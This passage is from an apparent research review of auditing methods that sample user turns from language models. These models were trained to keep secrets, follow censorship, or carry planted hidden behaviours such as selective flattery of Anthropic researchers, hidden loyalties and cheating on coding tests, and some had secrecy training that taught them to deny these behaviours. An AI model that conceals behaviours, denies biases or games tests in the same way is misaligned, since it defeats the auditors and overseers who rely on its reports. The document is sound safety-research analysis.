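They contrast their result with the rates that Marks and colleagues obtained, but for user turns the two studies hardly conflict. A method that reveals the secret in 1.2% of samples would produce no disclosures in 100 samples about 29% of the time. For narration, at 11.4%, that chance would be about one in 180,000, so the difference there is real. It could come from the different model or training method. Marks and colleagues also note that they had to keep their secrecy training short for technical reasons, and that longer training might have made the secret harder to extract.

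If the amount or type of secrecy training explains the difference, concealment first appears in the assistant's turns and spreads to the user's turns as training continues. Researchers could test this by saving the model at many points during secrecy training and sampling a few thousand user and assistant turns from each saved version. The argument for simulating the user holds only if, for some period of training, the assistant has stopped disclosing the secret but the simulated user still discloses it.

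### What the opening words contribute

Cywiński and colleagues report much higher success rates than Marks and colleagues, but they also give the model more help. They place the prefilled user turn after a refusal by the assistant and start it with words that introduce the answer, and the model completes it at temperature 0. They chose the wording that worked best on separate validation questions.

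The auditor, a small language model, is given the type of secret to look for, along with the original question, the reply and the completed user turn. For Taboo it gets one guess at the word, and a random guess would almost never be right. For User Gender it chooses between two options, so chance is 50%. For the Secret Side Constraint it makes five guesses at the hidden instruction, a judge model rates how close each comes in meaning, and the best rating counts. This task has no simple chance level, and a score of 97% means that the best guesses were on average nearly identical in meaning to the instruction, not that 97% of them were correct.

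| Model | Auditor sees only the question and reply | With a prefilled user turn | With a prefilled assistant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 1.1% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Secret Side Constraint | 13.4% | 96.8% | 95.9% |
| User Gender | 50.5% | 97.7% | 95.5% |

For the final column, the experimenter writes the start of an assistant reply that announces the secret, and the model finishes it. This works almost as well as prefilling the user's turn, which does better by one to three percentage points, a gap that the different wording of the two prompts could easily explain. The results are therefore strong evidence that prefilling works, but only weak evidence that the model drops its secrecy because it is writing as someone else. If that were the reason, the model should have kept withholding the secret when writing as the assistant, or at least done so more often.

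The supplied words do not contain the answer in any of the three cases. But they do specify what kind of answer must follow, and an untuned model would also produce that kind of answer. How much this undermines the result depends on the secret.

In the encoded-instruction test, the answer is already in the prompt, in a code that many capable models can read. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3.3 70B could decode some Base64 before they trained it, and they chose an auditor that cannot. If the untuned Llama receives the same encoded text and a user turn that announces its meaning, it may decode the text too. The score of 96.8% could then mostly measure skill at decoding. It would still show that the refusals are easy to bypass, but not that the user's voice gives access to hidden knowledge. They ran untuned models as a control for tools that read a model's internal activations,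 and found that the untuned Llama's decoding ability gave the auditor a minor signal. They report no such control for prefills.

*The user's gender.* An untuned Gemma would probably name a gender as well, since few other words fit the opening. But the published score averages the version trained on female users with the version trained on male users. Suppose that the untuned model says "female" in a share q of its completions. The same completions would be right in a share q of cases for one version and 1 − q for the other, so the average would be

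(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 50%,

whatever the value of q. A score of 97.7% must therefore reflect what the two versions learned. This is the clearest positive result in the study, though it hardly amounts to a confession. The secret is a fact about the user, and the user is the natural person to state it. The refusal examples taught the assistant to say that it could not determine the user's gender, which gives an imagined user no reason to be coy. The result mainly shows that training on the assistant's answers changed the user whom the model expects, even though those answers never state directly who the user is.

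For the taboo word, the prefilled user turn raised the auditor's success rate from 1.1% to 7.2%, which is still poor. Cywiński and colleagues believe that training strongly suppressed the English token for the secret word. They tested this with prefilled assistant replies. When the secret word was "gold", the model rarely refused to reveal it, but often gave a wrong answer such as "secret". When they combined the prefill with a request for the word in another language, the model revealed the secret far more often. It had evidently kept the concept but avoided the English token.

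If the same suppression explains the failure in user turns, this is another case of concealment extending beyond the assistant's turns. The training conversations may also contribute. Their users guess diamond, platinum and copper, and the assistant tells them each time that they are wrong. No user guesses correctly, because the secret word never appears in the data. A model that learned this pattern would write a user who guesses badly, whether or not it was concealing anything.

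An untuned control matters more for Taboo than for User Gender because Taboo's success rate is so low. A model that favours one of the three words when guessing would sometimes be right by chance. If the untuned Gemma guessed "moon" one time in five, it would be right in about 7% of cases across the three versions.

### Censorship that researchers did not plant

Casademunt and colleagues tried user prefills on the two Qwen3 models after reading that the method had worked on planted secrets. In one version, the model first answers the question as the assistant. The next user message contradicts that answer, then restates the question as an unfinished sentence, which the model completes. The restatement adds no facts, so any information not in the question has to come from the model.

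Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each text from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. It also checked which of the known facts the text stated or contradicted.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B, ordinary answer | Qwen3-32B, user prefill | Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary answer | Qwen3-VL-8B, user prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 42.8 | 37.9 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| Facts stated | 44.9% | 46.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
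| Texts that contradict a fact | 36.6% | 40.6% | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 0.2% |

Refusals almost disappeared, but the honesty score fell for both models. The smaller model's drop is within the variation between runs. Over ten samples per question, user prefills also brought out fewer facts than ordinary answers. The share of facts that Qwen3-32B stated correctly on balance fell from 69% to 54%, and the smaller model's share fell from 26% to 18%.

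The two models failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-8B ended its user messages so early that they rarely contained any information, so it both stated and contradicted fewer facts. Qwen3-32B usually completed the user's sentence and then wrote an answer without ending the user's turn. That answer was almost always still censored and often false. Leaving the model's initial answer out of the conversation made no difference.

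Much of the text that counted as Qwen3-32B's user turn was therefore another assistant answer. The low score shows that the method is a poor way to get facts out of this model. It is weaker evidence of what a user written by the model would reveal, because the model seldom stayed in that role. The scoring also rewards complete answers, while a user who objects to an answer would normally do so in a sentence or two. The method did occasionally succeed. In one published example, Qwen3-32B continues the user's objection by saying that China has allegedly restricted the Uyghur language in schools and replaced it with Mandarin, a claim its ordinary answer had left out.

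The same kind of restatement worked better when it began the assistant's reply, raising Qwen3-32B's honesty score to 53.4 and the smaller model's to 23.1. One would expect the opposite if censorship applied mainly to the assistant persona.

Plain text without chat formatting did better still, with scores of 62.9 and 34.8. The most effective prompt presents a transcript in which a censored Chinese AI avoids the question, followed by an analysis that introduces an unbiased AI, whose answer the model then writes. So changing the speaker can help, at least when the new speaker has a reason to speak. Marks and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues likewise got more from narration than from user turns. A narrator who has promised to explain the assistant must offer some explanation, whereas a user can just ask another question. But in such prompts the auditor also tells the model outright that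 something is wrong with the assistant, which an auditor who does not yet suspect anything would have no reason to do.

The censored models are hard to compare with an untuned version because the censorship came with the rest of Qwen's training. Casademunt and colleagues use GPT-4.1 mini as an uncensored reference, and its ordinary answers scored 94.0. A better control would be an uncensored open-weight model given the same user prefills. If its user turns also scored well below its ordinary answers, the user's turn would be a poor place to look for detailed facts even in an uncensored model.

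## How user-turn sampling compares with other auditing tools

An auditor could sample the user's turn or spend the same time asking the assistant questions. Finding out which works better requires many models with different secrets, and most studies so far have used only a few. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) made this comparison on 56 models by giving an automated auditor different tools and counting how often it worked out what was wrong with each model.

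### The models and the auditor

AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary replies. Others need a particular subject or user to bring them out, such as hostility to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, and planted each behaviour in two ways:

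- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations designed to bring out the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, with assistant-only loss.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of PRISM-4 in which researchers had noticed the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the others on 9%. To make the models more secretive, the researchers had one AI extract confessions from another that was playing PRISM-4, then rewrote its replies to remove the confessions. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten replies and another with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say. The KTO versions were more secretive.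 With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, there are 56 models in total.

In the original training data for the KTO models, an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The models learned to finish an answer and then invent the user's response. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 audit transcripts and found an invented user message in about a fifth of them, nearly all from KTO models. This mistake could have distorted the results for user-turn sampling in particular, because it trained the models directly on user turns. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The success rates in the March post predate this correction.

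The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold conversations with the model, and in most configurations it has one more tool. It knows that the model has a planted behaviour but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the guesses with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess captures it. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 on each model.

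### Scaffolding made the difference

One of the tools is bare user-turn generation, either after PRISM-4's system prompt alone or after a conversation. Another lets the agent write the first words of the assistant's reply, and another has the model continue plain text with no chat format. All three also have a *scaffolded* version, in which a second AI model writes a large batch of inputs for the tool.

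| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| User turns, assistant prefills or plain text, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded assistant prefills | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user turns | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded plain text | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

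Without scaffolding, adding user-turn sampling to ordinary questioning did not improve results. The difference between 35.5% and 34.5% is about nine runs in 896, too few to show that the tool made results worse.

The agent used the tool too little for it to help much. It typically sampled five to ten user turns and went back to asking questions, even when instructed to sample often. With scaffolding, the agent can request 100 samples in one call and add a hint about what to explore. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a different context for each sample, with a system message and sometimes a short exchange. The target model then writes the next user message.

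If 5% of generated user turns contain a useful clue, eight samples have about a 34% chance of including at least one, and 100 samples have a more than 99% chance. Varied contexts also help if the clue appears only in certain kinds of conversation, and the agent does not have to think of those contexts itself.

But this also makes the gain hard to attribute to the user's turn. The 25,000-token limit excludes tool outputs, so an agent with a scaffolded tool sees far more of the target's behaviour while writing the same amount itself. A fair control would have the second model write 100 ordinary questions and collect the assistant's answers. None of the 13 configurations in the study does this. Petri comes closest because it holds many conversations with the target automatically, but it follows a fixed set of scenarios that mostly concern sabotage. If scaffolded questions also found the behaviour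 in about half of the runs, there would be little reason to sample the user's turn except to find behaviours that questions miss.

Comparisons among the three scaffolded tools are fairer. Writing as the user did slightly better than completing a prefilled assistant reply and somewhat worse than continuing text with no roles. It had no clear advantage in the earlier experiments on planted secrets and censorship either. All three tools' scores may be a little high, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models.

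Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall, identified it in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised secrecy training and 82.6% on those with KTO secrecy training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are equal in size, so its average on the demonstration-trained models works out to about 31%. Plain chat achieved about 34% on models of that kind, so scaffolded text completion seems to have given no average advantage over it on that half of the benchmark.

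Sheshadri and colleagues report that scaffolding yields modest gains on demonstration-trained models, and that these gains largely disappear with KTO. On these hardest models, extra tools often made the agent worse by giving it false leads. The document-trained models are probably easier because, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku, their training data describes the secret in plain words.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained a small set of additional weights on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that adding those weights to a new model makes it describe its own behaviour. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Those figures come from the models before the correction, so the 59% can't be compared with the 58.0% for text completion in the newer results.

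### Users who work at Anthropic

User-turn sampling was most useful for finding a behaviour called Contextual Optimism, but averages hide this. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who doesn't mention Anthropic will see nothing odd, and the agent rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat. None of the tools that inspect the model's internals helped.

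With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version of the model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained version. The paper originally reported 16 of 16 for the demonstration-trained version. The correction did not involve retraining it, so the change gives some idea of how much such counts can vary between repeats of the experiment.

The generated users claimed to work at Anthropic. One example in the March post reads, "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems." The agent then introduced itself as an employee of various AI companies and noticed that the model favoured one of them.

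Here the simulated user reveals only the condition that triggers the behaviour, and ordinary questioning can then uncover the behaviour itself. It doesn't matter whether secrecy training affects the user turns the model writes, because that training taught the model to deny having a bias, and a user who mentions an employer is not admitting to one. Sampling user turns should therefore be most useful when the trigger is something about the user, such as a job, a nationality or a stated opinion. It is less useful when the behaviour appears with everyone, and ordinary chat often finds such behaviour anyway.

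The document-trained model learned the clue from its training documents. They describe how PRISM-4 treats Anthropic researchers, so the words and the association were both in the text it learned to predict. The clue is harder to explain in the demonstration-trained model. It saw many users who said they worked at Anthropic, but under assistant-only loss it was never directly rewarded for predicting such a user.

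The model may have learned the link to Anthropic from the assistant's replies, which did count in the loss. A reply praising an Anthropic researcher's plan is likely to mention Anthropic. If the model learned to associate PRISM-4's conversations with the company, it might then use the name when it writes as the user.

Another explanation is the overlap that Barbero and colleagues propose for reproduced training questions. To flatter Anthropic researchers selectively, the model has to detect them from the user's message. The weight changes that make it respond to this detail could also make it more likely to write it, even if no reply repeats the company's name.

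The scaffolding could also contribute. The second model's instructions describe the hidden behaviour as related to worries about AI safety, so some of the contexts it writes probably concern AI research. Given such a context, even an untuned Llama might write a user who works at a well-known AI company. The faulty KTO data did not contribute, because this demonstration-trained model had supervised secrecy training, which the error did not affect.

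One result from Shenoy and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. They applied their tool to nine models that had been trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The tool often got the models to report that they would comply with harmful requests, but never to mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the ciphers' names appeared only in user messages, which the models weren't trained to predict. If auditing tools generally can't recover information that appears only in text excluded from the loss, the Anthropic clue probably came through the assistant's replies. But their tool makes the assistant describe itself, and a model might well write something in a user turn that it can't report as the assistant.

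AuditBench already contains the models needed to test the effect of the contexts. Researchers could give the same contexts to the Contextual Optimism model, to untuned Llama and to demonstration-trained models with the other 13 behaviours, then compare how often the generated user works at Anthropic. Similar rates would suggest that the contexts produce these users. If only the Contextual Optimism model produced them, researchers could separate the other two explanations by training a second version on replies with every mention of Anthropic removed.

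The uncertainty about where the clue came from doesn't affect the audit's conclusion, because the agent confirmed the favouritism by testing for it.

### From a clue to a correct answer

An auditor can fail with a good tool. The tool's output has to contain evidence, the auditor has to notice it, and then the auditor has to infer the right behaviour from it. If E, N and C stand for these three events, and the auditor has no other source of evidence, then

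P(C) = P(E) × P(N | E) × P(C | E, N).

Any of the three factors could cause a low success rate. For example, the team that overlooked the secret in its samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku failed on the second.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the first factor separately. For user sampling, they generated 50 user messages from each model with only the standard system prompt. A judge model that knew the true behaviour decided whether each message would help an auditor who didn't know it. The researchers counted a tool as providing strong evidence about a model if the judge found at least 10% of the tool's outputs helpful.

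This measure can overrate or underrate a tool. The judge has the answer, so it may count a message as a clue when it would mean nothing to anyone else, although its instructions are to reject signals that a busy auditor would miss. A tool that produces one clear message in every 50 samples would fail the 10% test, even though a single such message can be enough for an auditor.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives all the outputs in one prompt and makes ten guesses. It doesn't have to decide which tool to use or how often, but it still has to notice the evidence and interpret it. In the full investigation, the agent must also gather the evidence. No test isolates noticing, but one could estimate it by checking whether the agent's logged observations include a clue after the agent has seen it.

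Tools that did well in the simpler tests often failed to help the full agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One cause is that the agent uses the tools too little, which scaffolding mostly addresses. Another is misleading output. For example, models steered towards honesty often report faults they don't have, and the agent wastes effort on them. Petri's transcripts helped the agent find excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But the agent relied on the transcripts so much that it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with plain chat.

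The last step can fail even with a clear clue. One planted behaviour is to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's internal features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for the cheating.

Generated user turns also give the auditor leads that still need testing. If the user is from Anthropic, the obvious test is to change the employer and see what happens. If the user asks about a new AI law, the turn suggests a subject but not what the model does with it, so the agent would have to compare the model's answers on AI laws with its answers on other laws. Still, in the earlier version of the results, scaffolded user sampling led the agent to the hostility to AI regulation in all 16 runs on one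 document-trained model, while plain chat never did.

### How far the percentages carry over

The success rates depend on generous rules. The agent has ten guesses, and any list of ten common faults in AI models would probably include flattery or excessive deference. Comparing the 35.5% with the success rate of ten guesses made without access to the model would show how much of it comes from investigation. The agent also knows that there is something to find. In practice the model may have no hidden behaviour, and a tool that always produces ten suspicions would then waste a lot of the auditor's time.

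*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter task for an auditor of PRISM-4 models. The auditor reads the model's answers to a set of questions, learns that the model may have a planted behaviour, and must name the single most likely one or say that there is none. Testing scaffolded user sampling under the same rule would better show its value, especially if the test also included models with nothing planted.

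Comparing a suspect model with a clean one can change what an auditor concludes. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with five smaller models of their own in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Each model misbehaves only when its system prompt indicates that nobody will review its answers, and each has a counterpart that behaves well regardless of the system prompt. The researchers tried five prompts that start the assistant's reply and five that recast the model as another character, with 100 samples per prompt. The misbehaving models and their counterparts showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. These prompts are not the same as sampling a user turn, but an auditor who had tested only the misbehaving models might have taken the results as evidence of a hidden behaviour.

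The main AuditBench results also come from a single starting model, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues made a second set from the smaller Qwen3 14B, but when Kane and colleagues screened 13 of those models, only seven passed a preset check that they showed their behaviour clearly. Missing a behaviour that a model barely has is weak evidence against an auditor.

All of the behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave traces that are easier to find than those of ordinary training. Half of the Contextual Optimism model's demonstration data, for example, consisted of thousands of conversations designed around one kind of user. In a commercial model, the conversations behind an unwanted bias might be a tiny share of its training conversations, and the generated users would rarely resemble the users in them. An auditor would need many more samples and some way to spot the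 unusual ones, such as comparing them with user turns from an earlier version of the model.

Once an auditor suspects a particular behaviour, they could switch to the method that Kane and colleagues propose. It involves briefly fine-tuning a small share of a model's weights on examples of the suspected behaviour, because a model that already has the behaviour somewhere should learn it faster than one that doesn't. This distinguished the seven Qwen models from the original Qwen3 14B, even when the examples were only related to the true behaviour. But the auditor has to know what to put in the examples, and generating a few hundred user turns is one easy way to get ideas.

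## Whether the generated user reacts to the assistant's answer

A generated user turn can be useful to an auditor even if it makes no sense as a reply. To test whether it does make sense as one, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave models a question, an answer and a user header, then checked whether the user message they generated reacted to the answer.

They are trying to measure *interaction awareness*, their term for a model encoding something about what comes after its own response. They reason that such a model should write a user turn that responds to something specific in the conversation, for example by asking the assistant to shorten the cover letter it has just written.

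### Related abilities

Interaction awareness differs from skill at the task. A maths benchmark ends when the model gives its answer, so a model can score well even if it can't predict the user's next message.

It also differs from *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. Tests of theory of mind usually ask a model about another person or agent, whereas the user turn shows what the model predicts will follow its own words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that a model's predictions about others are an unreliable guide to its own actions. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests, found that the chat versions of Llama 2 tended to be worse than the base versions at predicting another player's actions but better at responding to them. A chat model that writes poor user turns might likewise adapt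 well to its users.

Shekkizhar and colleagues require only a reaction that fits the conversation, whether or not a real user would have written it. Realistic user simulation instead aims to match real users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), for instance, compares simulators with real users whose messages the simulators have not seen. Predicting a real user's message is much harder than writing a reaction that fits. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues asked three frontier models to predict people's next messages from the conversation so far, and the predictions averaged 21.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning.

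### The probe and its labels

Shekkizhar and colleagues used five sets of test questions: GSM8K (grade-school maths), IFEval and IFBench (following detailed instructions), and GPQA Main and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For each question, the model first writes an answer as the assistant, then writes the next message after a bare user header. The main experiment uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

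After an automatic check for exact matches, a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, gives each message one of eight labels and decides whether it is a genuine follow-up. The *genuine follow-up rate* is

(number of user turns judged genuine) / (number of user turns generated).

The table gives the share of each label over all five sets.

| Label | What the generated user turn does | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
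|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible follow-up | Reacts to the conversation | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Previous-turn restatement | Repeats the user's question | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Assistant-turn restatement | Repeats or rewords the answer | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Meta-planning | Plans a response, as the assistant would | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| New task | Asks for something unrelated | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
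| Degenerate short text | Stops after almost nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Malformed artefact | Produces broken text or formatting | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| Other | Fits none of these | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen column covers 5,612 user turns, twice the 2,806 that GLM-4.7 alone produced. That total fits two Qwen models, but the study tested eight, so the 78.5% is probably not an average for the whole family.

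Each model family has a typical failure. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B solves a problem about how many people John lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 and beat 80% of them. The generated user then repeats the entire problem.

The larger gpt-oss model correctly works out how much fibre a robe needs, then writes a user turn that begins with a marker that normally opens its private reasoning. After the marker, it writes "We need to ensure final answer line exactly" and goes on to check the format. GLM-4.7 writes a résumé for a school leaver and then, as the user, writes "Here's a thinking process that leads to the suggested resume".

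The gpt-oss and GLM examples look like the same mistake, since both models continue reasoning as the assistant, but the judge labelled the first as restatement and the second as planning. Some of the difference between the two families may therefore come from how the judge assigned labels. Human annotators agreed with the judge much less often on these labels than on the yes-or-no decision.

### Better answers without more follow-ups

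Accuracy on GSM8K rises steeply with model size in the Qwen3.5 family, but the follow-up rate on the same problems never exceeds 1%.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups, GSM8K | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 13.1% |
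| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that interaction awareness is largely decoupled from accuracy. The GSM8K results show that a model can become very good at maths without writing follow-ups. But the follow-up rates are so close to zero that they barely vary, which makes them weaker evidence of how the two abilities are related. The science questions are more informative, because Qwen3.5-9B has a follow-up rate of 13.1% on them, while four larger Qwen models stay at or below 1.5%. In one of Qwen3.5-9B's follow-ups, the user points out that the question never gave the distance to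 the Large Magellanic Cloud and asks where the assistant got it.

Each model writes the user's reply to its own answer, so the test is harder for models that answer better. A user can object to a wrong or muddled answer but may have nothing to say after a correct answer to a sum. Giving every model the same recorded answers would remove this difference.

Real users would not score 100% either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified user messages in WildChat. If opening messages are excluded, its figures work out to about 55% new requests, 36% further attempts with feedback, 7% repetitions of the same prompt and 2% praise. In the *ThoughtTrace* conversations, which are longer, about 76% of later messages extend or build on the previous task. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.4% of user turns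 in multi-turn conversations make sense on their own.

A realistic rate might therefore be about 40% to 80%, depending on the conversations and on what counts as a reaction. Qwen's results are well outside this range, and its generated users repeat themselves roughly ten times as often as WildChat's users. But chat logs include only people who chose to write again. Someone who has received the correct answer to an arithmetic problem would usually leave, and the probe can only record that as a failure. A fairer human baseline would come from asking people to read the same questions and answers and write the next message.

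### Cutting the answer short

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether the probe responds to the assistant's answer by either cutting the answer off partway through or adding a general question, such as "What do you think?", to the end.

| Model | GSM8K, full → cut | GPQA Diamond, full → cut | IFBench, plain → with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.0% → 1.0% | 1.0% → 0.0% |
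| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.8% → 4.9% | 2.0% → 2.0% | 7.7% → 4.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2% → 5.8% | 1.0% → 18.7% | 1.0% → 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% → 24.2% | 20.7% → 65.7% | 1.3% → 25.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.0% → 55.0% | 2.0% → 39.4% | 4.7% → 5.0% |

GLM-4.7 and the larger gpt-oss model clearly respond to the missing text. The result for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond is doubtful because its rate with full answers is 20.7% in the study's main results, not 1.0%. Compared with 20.7%, cutting the answer made no meaningful difference. The large effects are more reliable, since GLM-4.7's rate on GSM8K with full answers is about 1% in both sets of results.

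Shekkizhar and colleagues take this sensitivity as evidence that interaction awareness is latent in these models. A model that predicts a user will complain about an incomplete answer would produce more follow-ups. But the model could also just be finishing the text. When the assistant's solution breaks off, the most likely continuation is the rest of the solution, and the user header may be too weak to prevent that.

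The judge can count such a continuation as genuine. In a published example, gpt-oss-120b, writing as the assistant, begins a chemistry problem by going through a list of compounds. The generated user turn, again marked as private reasoning, continues the work with "We need to decide" and examines one of the compounds. The judge scored it as a genuine follow-up, and Shekkizhar and colleagues defend the score, arguing that the text takes up a problem the assistant had left unresolved. The text does react to the content of the answer, but it isn't addressed to the assistant. If many of the turns after cut-off answers are like this one, the higher rates mostly measure the model's tendency to finish its own work.

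Some reactions to unfinished text are so standard that a model can produce them with little understanding of the user. In a chat log quoted in *ShareGPT implementation*, a forum thread about using such logs to test software, the assistant's story stops in mid-sentence and the user writes "can you continue?" Software sends similar messages, and *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) gives the fixed text that one system sends to a model whenever the model's reply hits the length limit. A model trained on enough of these exchanges could learn to follow an unfinished sentence with a request for more, whatever the sentence was about.

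To separate these possibilities, a researcher could sort the turns after cut-off answers into continued solutions, bare requests to go on, and remarks about a particular step. Only the remarks would be good evidence that the model is writing as someone who has read the answer. The researcher could also cut the answer at the end of a sentence, before the result, so that a person would still notice the missing result but the model would have no broken sentence to complete.

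The added question avoids the problem of unfinished text, but chat models learn to answer questions, so gpt-oss-120b may answer "What do you think?" whichever header comes next. GLM-4.7 hardly reacted in this test, even though it reacted most to cut-off answers on GSM8K. If one underlying ability explained both results, they would probably agree better.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that adding the question changed 99% of user turns for both GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b, but only 6.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. They interpret any change as a sign that the model attends to the question. However, under greedy decoding, even an irrelevant extra sentence can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text then differs from that point on. Long passages of reasoning contain many more of these close choices than a word-for-word copy of the prompt. Replacing the question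 with an irrelevant statement of the same length would show how much of the 99% comes from the question itself.

### Repetition as copying

Qwen's repeated questions may come from *induction heads*, parts of a language model that learn to continue repeated sequences (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again.

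The user header appears twice in the probe. The question followed the first one, so after the second, an induction head would predict the question's first word. Once the model has written that word, the same rule predicts the next, and so on through the question. Greedy decoding reproduces the question exactly as long as copying remains the most probable choice at each step.

This explains why Qwen's copies are often exact to the character and why changing the assistant's answer makes little difference to them. Shekkizhar and colleagues propose another cause, that developers may have trained the models mostly on single exchanges, which would make a new request the likely text after a user header. That alone would lead Qwen to write mostly new requests, but new tasks make up only 1.4% of its turns. The two causes could work together, because a model trained on few second user turns would have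 no strong tendency towards any particular kind of message, and copying could then determine what it writes.

The copying explanation also has to account for GLM-4.7 and the gpt-oss models, which repeat the question in only 20.2% and 11.9% of turns even though the user header appears twice in their context too. Induction heads form during ordinary training, so these models presumably have them, but their tendency to keep reasoning as the assistant seems to be stronger than their tendency to copy.

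When Shekkizhar and colleagues used recorded multi-turn conversations from HealthBench and Coval, follow-up rates rose to between 19% and 48%. They argue that richer conversations bring out an ability that the benchmark questions don't. Copying could also explain the rise. When a conversation already contains several different user messages, the model has no single message to repeat, and it can imitate the earlier follow-ups.

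*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to test this. With the heads that copy individual tokens disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. The same change to a Qwen model might produce a reworded question, which would still be repetition, only less literal. If the model reacted to the answer instead, copying had been hiding those reactions. Without access to the model's internals, a researcher could move the original question into the system prompt, so that no user message comes before the generated one. If the repetition then stopped, the first user header was probably triggering it.

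### Training for collaboration

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried to raise the follow-up rate by training Qwen3.5-2B with CollabLLM, a method for making assistants better at long conversations. According to Microsoft's introduction to the method, *CollabLLM*, ordinary training tends to improve the next response without considering the whole conversation. CollabLLM has simulated users continue the conversation and rewards responses that lead to a good outcome. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 multi-turn examples and another with reinforcement learning. Neither version was trained directly on writing user turns.

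| Measure | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 62.9% | 40.3% | 67.4% |
| Follow-ups, IFBench | 1.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | 2.0% | 46.0% | 9.1% |
| Follow-ups, HealthBench | 36.7% | 54.4% | 46.5% |
| Follow-ups, Coval | 19.4% | 45.2% | 29.0% |

Supervised training increased follow-ups much more than reinforcement learning did, but it also reduced the model's maths accuracy by more than a third. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this drop to forgetting or to overfitting the small training set. Reinforcement learning improved both follow-ups and accuracy, so a model can produce more follow-ups without losing accuracy.

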